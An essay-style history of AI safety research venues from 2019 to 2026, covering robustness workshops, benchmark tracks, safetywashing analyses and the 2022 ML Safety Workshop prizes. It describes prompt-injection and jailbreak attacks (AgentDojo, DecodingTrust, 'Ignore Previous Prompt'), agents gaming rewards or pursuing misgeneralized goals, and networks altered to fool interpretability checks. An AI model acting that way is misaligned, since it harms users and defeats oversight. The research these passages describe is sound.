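Ryan Carey tested quantilization, which Jessica Taylor of MIRI had proposed a few years earlier as a safer alternative to maximizing a reward. A quantilizer starts from ordinary behaviour, such as the plans that people would make, and ranks the plans by the written reward. It then picks one at random from the top fraction q. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 exploits a mistake in the reward and does harm. A maximizer will choose that plan if it has the highest score. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses at random among the best 100, so the chance of harm is 1%. In general:

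P(harm with quantilization) ≤ P(harm in ordinary behaviour) / q

Carey altered three standard test environments, including the video game Pinball, so that the reward the agent saw differed from the true one. In all three, the quantilizer avoided gaming the reward and scored higher on the true reward than an ordinary reinforcement learning agent or one that only imitated.

The guarantee weakens as an agent makes more decisions. If it quantilizes separately at each of ten steps with q = 0.5, the bound on harm grows by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The method also depends on ordinary behaviour being mostly harmless, and it cannot find good plans that people would never think of. The limits that companies later put on chatbot training follow the same basic idea.

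### The panel's warning

The panellists looked for overlaps between the areas. They expected better interpretability to help with every safety problem. They thought, much as Goodfellow had argued in 2017, that work on adversarial examples could help with alignment. But Krakovna reports a caution that similar problems may need different solutions, because some near-term methods may not be general enough for alignment.

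Adversarial training requires a developer to specify in advance which changes an attacker can make. For images, "no pixel changes by more than ε" is at least a clear rule. Nobody has an equally clear rule for the plans a capable agent might come up with, so the defence has no obvious counterpart for such agents. Goodfellow urged the workshop to look beyond small changes within a norm ball, and a second panel recommended studying more realistic attacks. That panel also wanted complex environments for testing alignment, such as a Minecraft task in which an agent must build something new without touching what is already there.

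### Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning

A month later, on 14 June 2019, a much more technical workshop series began at ICML in Long Beach. Its organizers included Tom Dietterich, who had helped run the reliability workshops, and Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley. The organizers wanted neural networks that could recognize unfamiliar inputs, estimate their confidence accurately and cope with corrupted or adversarial data. Google and DeepMind paid for travel awards.

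Kilian Weinberger told the first workshop that deep networks are usually badly calibrated but that this is easy to fix. The fix works when new data resemble the old. In a large comparison published the same year, Yaniv Ovadia, one of the presenters, and colleagues found that it worked much less well once the data shifted. Suchi Saria's keynote had "safety" in its title, though it was about how predictors fail and how to prevent those failures.

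The series grew quickly when ICML moved online during the pandemic. ICML's *Poster Session* lists 140 posters for 2020, and *Accepted Papers* lists 108 papers for 2021. Being able to attend without travelling may explain some of the growth, but the organizers also widened the subject. *Call for Papers* (Lakshminarayanan, 2020) added new datasets and tests for measuring performance under shifted data as topics.

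The workshops' stated purpose also changed a little. In 2019 the aim was for models to "reliably predict" in open environments, and by 2021, in ICML's *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning*, it was for them to be "safely deployed" there. The invited speakers in 2021 discussed large-scale uncertainty estimates, image recognition and the testing of language systems, and the programme was no more concerned with alignment than before.

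### Security, decisions, control and cooperation

NeurIPS hosted related workshops on several other subjects. Few organizers published attendance figures, so the table lists the number of accepted submissions or presenters where available.

| Workshop | Organizers | Contributed work |
|---|---|---|
| Security in Machine Learning, NeurIPS 2018 | Papernot, Steinhardt, Fredrikson, Chaudhuri, Tramèr | – |
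| Uncertainty and Robustness, ICML 2019 | Li, Lakshminarayanan, Hendrycks, Dietterich, Gilmer | 45 spotlight presenters |
| Safety and Robustness in Decision-making, NeurIPS 2019 | Ghavamzadeh, Mannor, Yue, Petrik, Chow | about 80 poster presenters |
| Uncertainty and Robustness, ICML 2020 | Li, Hendrycks, Snoek, Dietterich, Lakshminarayanan | 140 posters |
| Cooperative AI, NeurIPS 2020 | Bachrach, Dafoe, Graepel, Hadfield and others | 26 posters |
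| Uncertainty and Robustness, ICML 2021 | Lakshminarayanan, Hendrycks, Li, Snoek, Chiappa, Nowozin, Dietterich | 108 papers |
| Safe and Robust Control, NeurIPS 2021 | Balakrishna, Thananjeyan, Brown, Petrik, Zeilinger, Herbert | – |
| Cooperative AI, NeurIPS 2021 | Hughes, Jaques, Foerster, Bullard, Brown | 35 papers |

NeurIPS's *Workshop on Security in Machine Learning* was meant to bring computer security experts together with machine learning researchers. Its organizers blamed many of the weaknesses in machine learning systems on designers who had assumed the surroundings would be harmless. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the organizers, had made much the same complaint in the calls for the reliability workshops. He also helped organize a 2017 workshop on computer security and ICLR's *Debugging Machine Learning Models* (2019), whose abstract likewise mentions "safety challenges".

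The workshop on decision-making attracted engineers and statisticians. Its organizers listed driving, power systems, health care and finance as applications (NeurIPS, 2019), and a speaker from Ford discussed rules for self-driving cars. The workshop also covered alignment topics under other names. For example, one speaker discussed safe imitation learning when the human demonstrator's reward is unknown, which is also the starting point of inverse reinforcement learning. NeurIPS's *Safety and Robustness in Decision-making* lists Krakovna among the poster presenters. Two years later, Shah gave a talk and Hadfield-Menell joined a panel at the control workshop, according to NeurIPS's *Safe and Robust Control of Uncertain Systems*.

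Cooperative AI was different because its founders were promoting a new subject. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) set out a research agenda, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, in the same week as the first workshop. The agenda covered how machines and people can reach agreements that leave everyone better off, and what stops them. The speakers listed by the Cooperative AI Foundation (2020) included James Fearon, a political scientist who studies war and cooperation between states, and Gillian Hadfield. The organizers also asked for research on the harms of cooperative skills, such as machines colluding against people.

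At least five of the 26 posters in 2020 were about learning or comparing the rewards that people want machines to pursue, a larger share than alignment had at Safe Machine Learning. But all five had Stuart Russell or Anca Dragan, both at Berkeley, among their authors, so the connection depended on a few people, as it had in 2017. For the second workshop, described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Workshops* (2021), the organizers offered to pair junior researchers with senior mentors, which gave newcomers a way to get involved without already knowing someone.

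### Did technical framing help?

The Uncertainty and Robustness workshop had four times as many posters in 2020 as the Safe Machine Learning workshop had papers. This count would be better evidence that technical names attracted an audience for safety if it showed how many contributors took up a safety question they would otherwise have ignored. Statisticians had studied uncertainty for decades and could probably have filled a workshop on it without help from people worried about advanced AI.

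It is also doubtful that organizers needed to present safety work under other names, because by 2019 the word "safety" was not driving many people away, at least when organizers defined it broadly. The New Orleans workshop had "Safe" as the first word of its title, and 30 of its 35 papers were still on near-term subjects. At AAAI, a large general AI conference outside the main three, the 2019 workshop on AI safety had keynotes from IBM and the US defence research agency DARPA, according to CSER (2019).

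Only five of the workshop's 35 papers were about alignment, but few people worked on alignment in 2019, and this was probably far more than their share of the field. The small number is therefore weak evidence that robustness work pushed alignment to the margin. Hostile reviewers are also an unlikely explanation, since several leading alignment researchers reviewed for the workshop. Alignment researchers had other places to talk too, including the unconferences that some of them held alongside NeurIPS in 2018 and 2019.

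The framing probably did have a drawback, though a different one. If every defence against altered pixels counts as safety research, a laboratory can do a great deal of it without examining its systems' objectives. Safe Machine Learning's organizers tried to prevent this by putting specification first, but still received mostly robustness papers.

"Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning", one of the 108 papers at the 2021 Uncertainty and Robustness workshop, shows how the technical vocabulary could help alignment. Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the right-hand end. The agent had kept its abilities under the shift in data but not its goal. The experiment would be familiar to a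 robustness researcher, but a test that measured only whether the agent could still play would have missed the failure.

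## 2021–2026: tracks open to safety evaluation and argument

Koch, Langosco and colleagues mainly contributed a test that exposed a failure, rather than a better way to train an agent, and tests were hard to publish at NeurIPS at the time. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*, Vanschoren and Yeung (2021) counted fewer than five accepted papers a year that proposed a new dataset, and about ten that systematically compared algorithms across many datasets. They argued that researchers kept returning to the same few popular datasets, even when these were toy problems or heavily biased, because a method that beat the best earlier result on one had a good chance of acceptance.

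The new track accepted papers whose main contribution was a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems). According to NeurIPS's *Datasets and Benchmarks*, the track had separate proceedings in 2021, and its papers have appeared in the main conference proceedings since 2022.

The new track suited people who test systems for safety. If a team found that a chatbot leaked private information when asked in a certain way, a main-track reviewer could reasonably ask what the team proposed to do about it. In the new track, the team only had to demonstrate the leak and supply the materials for others to repeat the test. The team also got an archival publication, which a workshop could not provide.

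### How the review differs

Vanschoren and Yeung changed the review so that reviewers could see the authors' names, because many datasets cannot be moved to an anonymous website. They also required authors to explain how they had collected their data, how others should use it ethically and who would maintain it.

The chairs have since made the track more like the main one, partly to protect its reputation. In 2025 they adopted most of the main track's procedures and required authors to make data and code available at submission. Scoring still differs. Scores run high and bunch together because a dataset is rarely "technically incorrect", as the chairs wrote in NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). The chairs therefore asked senior area chairs to rank their papers and to justify in writing any paper that scored below the track's average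 of 4.25.

NeurIPS surveyed reviewers after the 2025 round, and 11% of the 155 who replied had judged papers without directly inspecting the datasets. This is a particular worry for safety tests, because reviewers can miss badly labelled questions if the paper is well written.

The track grew quickly. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers* (Vanschoren and Yeung, 2021) gives the figures for its first year, and NeurIPS (2022), NeurIPS (2023) and NeurIPS (2024) give those for the next three. The 2023 fact sheet lists 487 submissions for 2022, but the track's own announcement lists 447.

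| Year | Submitted | Accepted | Rate | Main-track rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 484 | 174 | 36.0% | – |
| 2022 | 447 | 163 | 36.5% | – |
| 2023 | 987 | 322 | 32.6% | 26.1% |
| 2024 | 1,820 | 460 | 25.3% | 25.8% |
| 2025 | 1,995 | – | – | 24.5% |

In 2023 the track was still an easier route into the proceedings than the main one. By 2024 the odds were about the same.

### Testing chatbots and agents

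*DecodingTrust*, by Boxin Wang and colleagues, won the track's 2023 award for a benchmark. It tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy, fairness and several kinds of robustness. GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy on standard tests. But it was more vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), possibly because it followed the misleading instructions more precisely. Both models are now out of date, but an improvement in following instructions can also help an attacker in other models.

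The author list is evidence that researchers from different fields were working together. Dawn Song and Bo Li came from computer security and adversarial machine learning. Their co-authors included Mantas Mazeika and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit that works on catastrophic risks.

The following year, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published the PRISM dataset in the track. About 1,500 people from 75 countries held roughly 8,000 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers, and the dataset links each rating to a profile of the rater. Companies train chatbots on similar ratings, usually without publishing who the raters were. Kirk and colleagues showed that the choice of raters affects which model ranks highest, so a claim that a model is "aligned with human preferences" is incomplete unless it specifies whose preferences.

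AgentDojo, also from 2024, tests agents that use tools such as email and online banking. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues hid hostile instructions in the material an agent reads, an attack called prompt injection. For example, a user might ask for a summary of recent messages, one of which contains an order to send money to a stranger. The software then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. Both checks are necessary because an agent that did nothing would resist every attack but complete no tasks. The benchmark has 97 tasks and 629 attack cases. The best agents of 2024 completed fewer than two-thirds of the tasks even without attacks, and attacks on the best performers succeeded less than a quarter of the time.

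### Safetywashing

With so many tests available, a developer could train a larger model, see its safety scores rise and announce progress on safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, most of whom worked at CAIS, examined how often the scores would have risen anyway. The paper appeared in the same track, whose scope included analyses of other people's benchmarks.

They began with 26 chat models and twelve ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. After putting the results on a common scale, they calculated the weighted average that best separated the models (the first principal component) and used it as each model's capability score. It accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

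An invented example with five models shows the calculation. Number the models from 1, the least capable, to 5, the most capable. On a test of truthfulness, let their ranks from worst to best be 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, so only the top two have swapped places. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9

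Now suppose their ranks for resisting jailbreaks are 4, 2, 5, 1 and 3. The squared differences add up to 26, so ρ = −0.3. A developer can climb the first ranking just by building a more capable model, but greater capability does not help in the jailbreak ranking and may slightly hurt.

The real results varied about as much. Higher scores mean safer in every row.

| Test | Subject | Correlation with capability |
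|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | refusing harmful requests | −31% |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

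For comparison, the ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. By that standard, TruthfulQA was another capability test. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem.

The cause can be as small as a choice of formula. Take calibration. Model A is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, which is perfect calibration. Model B is right 90% of the time but always reports 100%. The Brier score, a common measure for which lower is better, is the sum of two terms:

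(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Model A scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, and Model B scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Lower scores are better, and the overconfident Model B wins because the second term favors the more accurate model. If researchers use only the square root of the first term, Model A scores 0 and Model B scores 0.10, so the better-calibrated model wins. Across real chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for the square-root measure.

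### Replies to the paper

The team posted a summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers. A reader of the summary pointed out that correlation ignores the size of a change. If every model scores between 90.0 and 90.5 in exact order of capability, the correlation is perfect, but nobody can advertise a half-point gain as a breakthrough. The reader suggested measuring how steeply a safety score rises with capability. That seems right, since a company would put the rise in a press release, not the correlation.

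The correlations also depend on which models were tested. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* acknowledges that TruthfulQA seemed less tied to scale among weaker models, and expects that sycophancy could likewise become more closely tied to scale in stronger models. The percentages in the table describe models from 2024 and earlier and may not hold for current ones.

A low correlation does not prove that a test is good, as Ren and colleagues say. A test that scored models by coin flips would also have a correlation near zero.

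I think their broadest conclusion is the least secure.

Ren and colleagues call alignment theory, which reasons from large risks down to research problems, "a counterproductive paradigm". Their evidence on alignment itself comes from two rankings of chatbots by human preference, neither of which would detect an agent that runs past the coin. A high correlation may therefore mean that the tests miss the failures theorists worry about, a possibility Ren and colleagues also raise.

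Some of the same researchers then built the kind of test they had recommended, one that separates honesty from knowledge. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares what models say when pressured to lie with what they say without that pressure. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

### Checking the tests

Other researchers began examining safety tests too. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four tests of agent safety, including AgentDojo, on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. They had AgentDojo results for only five models, too few for a conclusion. The other three tests ranked the same 18 models differently. The small model Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks, but the worst score on R-Judge for recognizing harmless behaviour as harmless. AgentHarm scores agents on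 how much of a harmful task they complete, so a model can look safe because it is too weak to finish.

R-Judge had a cruder flaw. In it, a model reads records of agents at work and labels them safe or unsafe. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time is right in 52.7% of its accusations and misses nothing. The test's headline measure, F1, combines those two rates:

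F1 = (2 × 0.527 × 1) / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe from unsafe to some degree.

The audit also shows that small samples can mislead. Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm with seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared with 18 models (+0.02).

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for known risks specified in advance and 79% relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates, which ignore how often a situation arises and how much harm it does. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. Multiplying the failure rates by how common each kind of request is in real conversations gives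 about 1 unrefused request in 90,000 for self-harm and 1 in 15,000 for hate, a sixfold difference. Self-harm would look like the minor problem if judged by frequency alone, so developers also need a measure of severity. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks included a severity measure, and 14 of those justified it.

At NeurIPS 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, presented a joint review of 445 language-model benchmarks. According to the institute's *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025), popular benchmarks often do not reliably measure what their designers intend.

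### Evaluations and Datasets

For 2026, NeurIPS renamed the track Evaluations and Datasets and made the study of evaluation a main purpose. In its announcement, NeurIPS (2026) defines evaluation as everything people use to support claims about an AI system, and lists auditing and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find weaknesses) alongside datasets and metrics. Submissions need not "beat a baseline", and negative results are welcome. Audits of datasets had been in scope since 2021, but a paper like Wang and colleagues' now fits the track's central purpose. In its reviewing guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) has a separate category for auditing and stress-testing evaluations, and tells reviewers that exposing a failure can count as original work.

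Anonymous review is now the default, but the NeurIPS (2026) call for papers allows an exception for datasets that authors cannot anonymize for scientific or ethical reasons.

The rules on openness are awkward for some safety work, because public test questions can end up in a model's training data and a dataset about weapons may itself be dangerous. Authors may keep some questions private, but NeurIPS (2026) tells them that the public part must be the main contribution. It allows restricted access only where the public good requires it, through an established procedure open to a large section of the public. A team with a hazardous dataset may have to publish a weaker version or submit elsewhere.

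Safety papers now divide between two tracks. For example, a new defence against prompt injection belongs in the main track, while a new way to measure such attacks belongs in Evaluations and Datasets. The organizers expect that track's wider scope to attract papers that would previously have gone to the main track. Safety research could therefore shrink as a share of the main track while growing at the conference as a whole.

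### Position papers, AAAI and keywords

In 2024, ICML opened a track for position papers, which suits some safety claims that need an argument more than an experiment. In one of the first papers the track accepted, Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that AI companies should promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their systems in good faith.

NeurIPS followed in 2025 and was far more selective, accepting 40 papers, about 8% of the roughly 500 it considered in full. It also gave the track two panels at the conference (NeurIPS, 2025). ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026), a German research institute, lists five position papers by its researchers at ICML 2026, two of them directly about safety. One argues that safety must come before the deployment of open-ended agents, and the other that safe models do not guarantee safe societies.

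AAAI, a general AI conference outside the main three, went further and gave safety its own track. It ran a special track on safe and robust AI in 2023, added "responsible" to the name in 2024, and ran one on AI alignment in 2025 and 2026. Authors no longer had to present alignment as a kind of robustness, though a separate track also makes it easier for everyone else to skip the subject.

The least visible change was in the submission forms, where authors choose a subject area that helps the conference find suitable reviewers. NeurIPS offered "safety in machine learning" as an area in 2024. ICLR's 2024 form listed safety under "societal considerations", and its 2025 form put "alignment" first in the label, before fairness, safety and privacy. This gave alignment papers an obvious place in the main track, but the area also covered studies of biased hiring software and leaked medical records,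 so the number of papers in it is a poor measure of how many concern alignment.

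## 2022: the ML Safety Workshop and its prizes

In 2022 the organizers of the Workshop on Machine Learning Safety at NeurIPS asked authors whether their work had any bearing on human extinction, which none of the tracks or forms described above did, and offered $50,000 in prizes for good answers. They believed the workshop was the first at a top machine learning conference to emphasize existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

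The claim is roughly right. The 2015 symposium took no papers, and the 2019 Safe Machine Learning workshop took a few on long-term safety but offered no reward for discussing extinction. The five organizers in 2022 were Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt, Nicholas Carlini and Krakovna, who had also helped run the 2019 workshop.

The organizers were more open about existential risk when they announced the workshop to readers already worried about AI, and brought it up in the second sentence. Their description in the conference programme, NeurIPS's *Workshops*, mentioned only "long-term and long-tail safety risks". A researcher who read only that description would have expected something like the earlier reliability workshops.

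### Four research areas

The workshop took its structure from the research roadmap *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which divided the subject into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Three of the roadmap's four authors, all but John Schulman of OpenAI, organized the workshop.

If a bank lets a chatbot answer its customers, the chatbot needs robustness to stick to its instructions when a fraudster tries to talk it out of them. Monitoring would let the bank detect such attempts, or detect a trojan, a hidden fault that makes a network suddenly change its behaviour under particular conditions. Alignment concerns the goals the chatbot pursues, since one rewarded for selling loans may push them on people who can't repay. Systemic safety means using machine learning against wider dangers, for instance to detect cyberattacks on the bank's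 network.

The first three areas correspond roughly to the robustness, assurance and specification headings of the 2019 workshop. The fourth, systemic safety, was new. It included helping public servants make better decisions and helping people or machines cooperate, which brought cooperative AI under the safety heading. It is also the most loosely defined of the four, because many useful applications of machine learning arguably improve somebody's decisions.

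### Speakers and audience

NeurIPS held its in-person workshops in New Orleans on 2 and 3 December and at least 15 more online on 9 December, including the safety workshop. Researchers could join it without paying for a flight, but nobody could drop in while passing the room, which is how many people end up at a workshop outside their own subject.

NeurIPS's *Panel Discussion* (2022) lists Sharon Li, Bo Li and Dorsa Sadigh as the panellists, and NeurIPS's *Live Panel Discussion with the Invited Speakers* (2022) confirms that they were invited speakers. All three were professors with established work on ordinary machine learning problems, which was a good sign for anyone hoping to reach the wider field. Sharon Li studied how networks can recognize unfamiliar inputs, and Bo Li studied adversarial attacks. Sadigh, a roboticist, gave a talk titled *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*.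 On the same day, Bo Li was also an organizer of another online workshop, Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning, which aimed to connect researchers in security, privacy, fairness and ethics. The two workshops probably competed for an audience.

CAIS, which funded the prizes, later put the cost at about $200 per participant on a budget of $110,000, which implies about 550 participants, including authors. Its attendance estimate was very rough and counted anyone who watched at least one complete presentation, which is easy to do from home. The audience was probably several times the size of Safe Machine Learning's, but many people may have stayed for only one talk.

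### What the papers were about

A few hours before the workshop began, *ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety* (2022), an AI safety newsletter, picked out 15 workshop papers. Several would have suited the Uncertainty and Robustness series, including two on how to classify inputs that differ from a model's training data. Another proposed a better formula for predicting how performance changes as models grow, which is not obviously related to safety.

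Other teams tested methods that alignment researchers were counting on and found problems. One team found that debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers so that a non-expert human can choose between them, did not help people answer questions better. Another team studied feature visualization, in which researchers produce an image that strongly activates part of a network to learn what that part detects. They showed that someone can alter a network so that these images are misleading. A developer who relied on the images to check for hidden goals could therefore miss a network built or trained to fool the check.

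Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate questioned a basic assumption of reinforcement learning, that any task can be expressed as maximizing a numerical reward. Their counterexample is an instruction to always be able to return to the starting point. Rewards depend on what happens, so they can't capture a requirement about what could happen. For example, two robots might drive down identical corridors and never turn back, but a door locks behind one of them. A reward based on their journeys would give both the same score, even though only the robot that could still return followed the instruction.

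Skalse and Abate also shared a best-paper award with Charlie Griffin and Lewis Hammond for "All's Well That Ends Well". According to the University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*, the four studied penalties that prevent side effects while still allowing an agent to finish its task. Allowing the agent to finish is the difficult part. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a parcel. The short route breaks a vase, and the long one loses a point for the extra time. With no penalty, the robot takes the short route, for 10 points instead of 9. If the designer subtracts 4 points for a change as large as a broken vase, the short route is worth 6, so the robot takes the long one. But delivering the parcel also changes the world, and if the penalty for all change is too heavy, the best plan is to stay at the depot. The measure of distance between states of the world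 therefore has to distinguish delivering the parcel from breaking the vase.

Another award went to *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022), which described attacks on GPT-3, the language model behind many commercial products at the time. A company typically wrote an instruction, such as "correct the grammar of the following text", and added whatever the customer typed. The model received both as one piece of text, so a customer could type a new instruction. The paper studied "goal hijacking", in which the model abandons the company's task for the attacker's, and "prompt leaking", in which it reveals the company's hidden instruction. Simple handwritten inputs were enough for both.

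The workshop was well timed, coming nine days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to *ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety*, hundreds of people on Twitter had already found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards, including getting it to disclose its hidden instructions. Prompt injection later became a standard subject for safety tests such as AgentDojo. People could study these problems without holding any view about extinction, and the best-paper prize probably did little to draw them to the subject.

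### Paying people to think about extinction

According to the ML Safety Newsletter, which CAIS publishes, half of the $100,000 in prizes would go to the best papers and half to papers that discussed their relevance to reducing catastrophic or existential risks from AI. Submissions closed on 30 September.

The same issue advertised other safety prizes of $625,000 for forecasting world events, $250,000 for finding tasks at which larger language models do worse, and $100,000 for detecting moral ambiguity. The workshop's second prize was unusual in that authors could win it without changing their research. They could, for example, add an appendix to a paper on adversarial examples.

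Prize money gave doctoral students a respectable reason to read arguments about AI and extinction, which is a large part of the case for it. In 2022 they had little other professional reason to, and might have worried that a supervisor or reviewer would find the subject embarrassing. The organizers also required entrants to engage with existing arguments for existential risk, or with strategies to reduce it, so a winner would have had to read some of them. Putting an argument in writing opens it to criticism, so if an author claims that a method will make advanced AI safer, a reader can ask whether it will also make AI advance faster.

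Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika had published a template for such analyses earlier in 2022. Authors who used it had to name the hazards their work addressed and describe a future situation in which the work might prevent a large loss of life. They also had to acknowledge weaknesses, such as a heavy dependence on human reliability, and describe a way the work could speed up progress in general AI capabilities. These last two requirements are the useful ones because answering them honestly may make an author look worse.

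Prize money could encourage lip service, since writing an appendix takes much less effort than changing a research programme, and an author can delete it before sending the paper to the main track. In 2020, NeurIPS asked everyone for a statement on the broader impact of their work, then replaced it with a checklist the next year. A prize is better than a compulsory statement in one respect, because judges reward quality and anyone who isn't interested can write nothing. But the judges' own beliefs then matter. The organizers' requirement to engage with existing arguments seems to allow an author to win by arguing that the case for existential risk is weak. However, the newsletter's wording, about how a paper relates to *reducing* the risks, suggests an essay that treats the risks as real and explains how the paper helps.

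An analysis of Perez and Ribeiro's attack might argue that an attacker can make a grammar checker produce insults today, and could redirect money or infrastructure if companies later give similar models control of them. This argument is sensible, but to show that the attack could lead to extinction, an author would also need to explain why people would hand over that much control without fixing the flaw. An experiment on GPT-3 provides no evidence either way. A judge could tell a good analysis from a bad one by whether the author noticed this gap.

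The winning analyses attracted much less attention than the technical results. CAIS's one-sentence description of the workshop in its list of past projects does not mention the analyses. When the University of Oxford announced its researchers' award, it described their method for avoiding side effects but did not mention existential risk. The omission is natural for a best-paper award, but it suggests how readily a university could celebrate the research and ignore the argument that the organizers had wanted to attach to it.

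In a later assessment of the prize, CAIS assumed that entrants had not worked on significantly more relevant subjects for the workshop than they would have anyway. It thought the analyses, together with the usual effects of taking part in a workshop, might plausibly have slightly shifted what entrants studied afterwards.

### Putting a number on the workshop

That assessment was a cost-effectiveness model that CAIS published in 2023. It compared three programmes from NeurIPS 2022: the workshop, the Trojan Detection Challenge (a contest to find hidden faults in networks) and the ML Safety Social. *ML Safety NeurIPS Social* (Krueger, Lummis and Clymer, 2022) advertised the social as a "semi-structured" meet-up for anyone interested in AI safety.

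The unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of work, done now and at peak productivity, by a research scientist of average ability who studies adversarial robustness. Other people and subjects count for more or less than this. For each participant:

QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI) dt

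Scientist-equivalence is the value of an hour of the person's work compared with an hour of a research scientist's. Relevance compares the subject with adversarial robustness, which has a value of 1. The integral covers the following 60 years. CAIS calculated the total with and without the programme, took the difference as the benefit, and divided it by the cost in millions of dollars.

It began with a deliberately simple case in which a programme spends $100,000 on 100 identical researchers who would otherwise do nothing relevant to safety. The programme raises the relevance of their work from 0 to 0.01 for 60 years. Each researcher therefore contributes 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 QARYs, and all 100 contribute 60. At a cost of $0.1 million, that is 600 QARYs per $1 million.

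CAIS then replaced the simple assumptions one at a time. The table shows QARYs per $1 million after each change.

| After accounting for | Social | Workshop | Trojan Detection Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual costs and numbers of participants | 34,000 | 3,100 | 1,800 |
| Types of researcher | 77,000 | 6,500 | 690 |
| Relevance of their research | 394,000 | 47,000 | 5,500 |
| Productivity, people leaving AI, and discounting | 29,000 | 3,300 | 390 |

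The estimates in the second row depend on who took part. CAIS counted a professor as 10 scientists and an engineer or doctoral student as a tenth of a scientist, though it gave students credit for the jobs they might get later. The workshop drew professors, which doubled its estimate, while the contest's estimate fell by more than half because many of its entrants were engineers.

For relevance, CAIS rated research on trojans 10 times as valuable as research on adversarial robustness. It guessed that half of the contest's scientists, professors and students would have been working on relevant trojan research anyway, and that the rest would have been working on subjects with a relevance of 0.1. The average is therefore 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 5.05. It then assumed that the contest moved 2% of their research towards trojans, which raised the average to about 5.15, a lasting effect of 0.1. For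 the workshop and social, the effects were between about 0.05 and 0.1. All three effects are much larger than the 0.01 in the simple example, which is why the estimates rise so steeply in the third row.

The last row reduces them again by a factor of about 14, mostly because CAIS treated research done a year later as worth 20% less. At that rate, 60 equal years of work are worth only about 5 years of work today (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on), which alone is a reduction by a factor of 12. CAIS's reason was that young fields often grow exponentially, so people who join early have more influence on them. CAIS thought it reasonable to suppose that mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network's internal parts compute, would have 20% more researchers if it had started a year sooner. Others think the best safety research will need more advanced models to study, in which case later work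 could be worth more. The discount barely affects how the three programmes rank, since all of them try to change research immediately.

### Were the prizes worth it?

CAIS also estimated the value of some alternatives.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop with $75,000 less in prizes (hypothetical) | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
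| ML Safety Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| One scientist studying trojans for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| One doctoral student studying trojans for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

Prizes made up $100,000 of the workshop's $110,000 budget. The second and third rows show that cutting $75,000 of the prize money lowers the benefit from 360 QARYs to 250. The last $75,000 therefore produced 110 QARYs, or about 1,470 per $1 million, which is less than half the workshop's average and about a fifth of the rate for the cheaper version. That is still well above the contest's rate, so by CAIS's standards the money was not wasted, but a second cheap workshop would have been a much better use of it, if CAIS could have found organizers and a slot.

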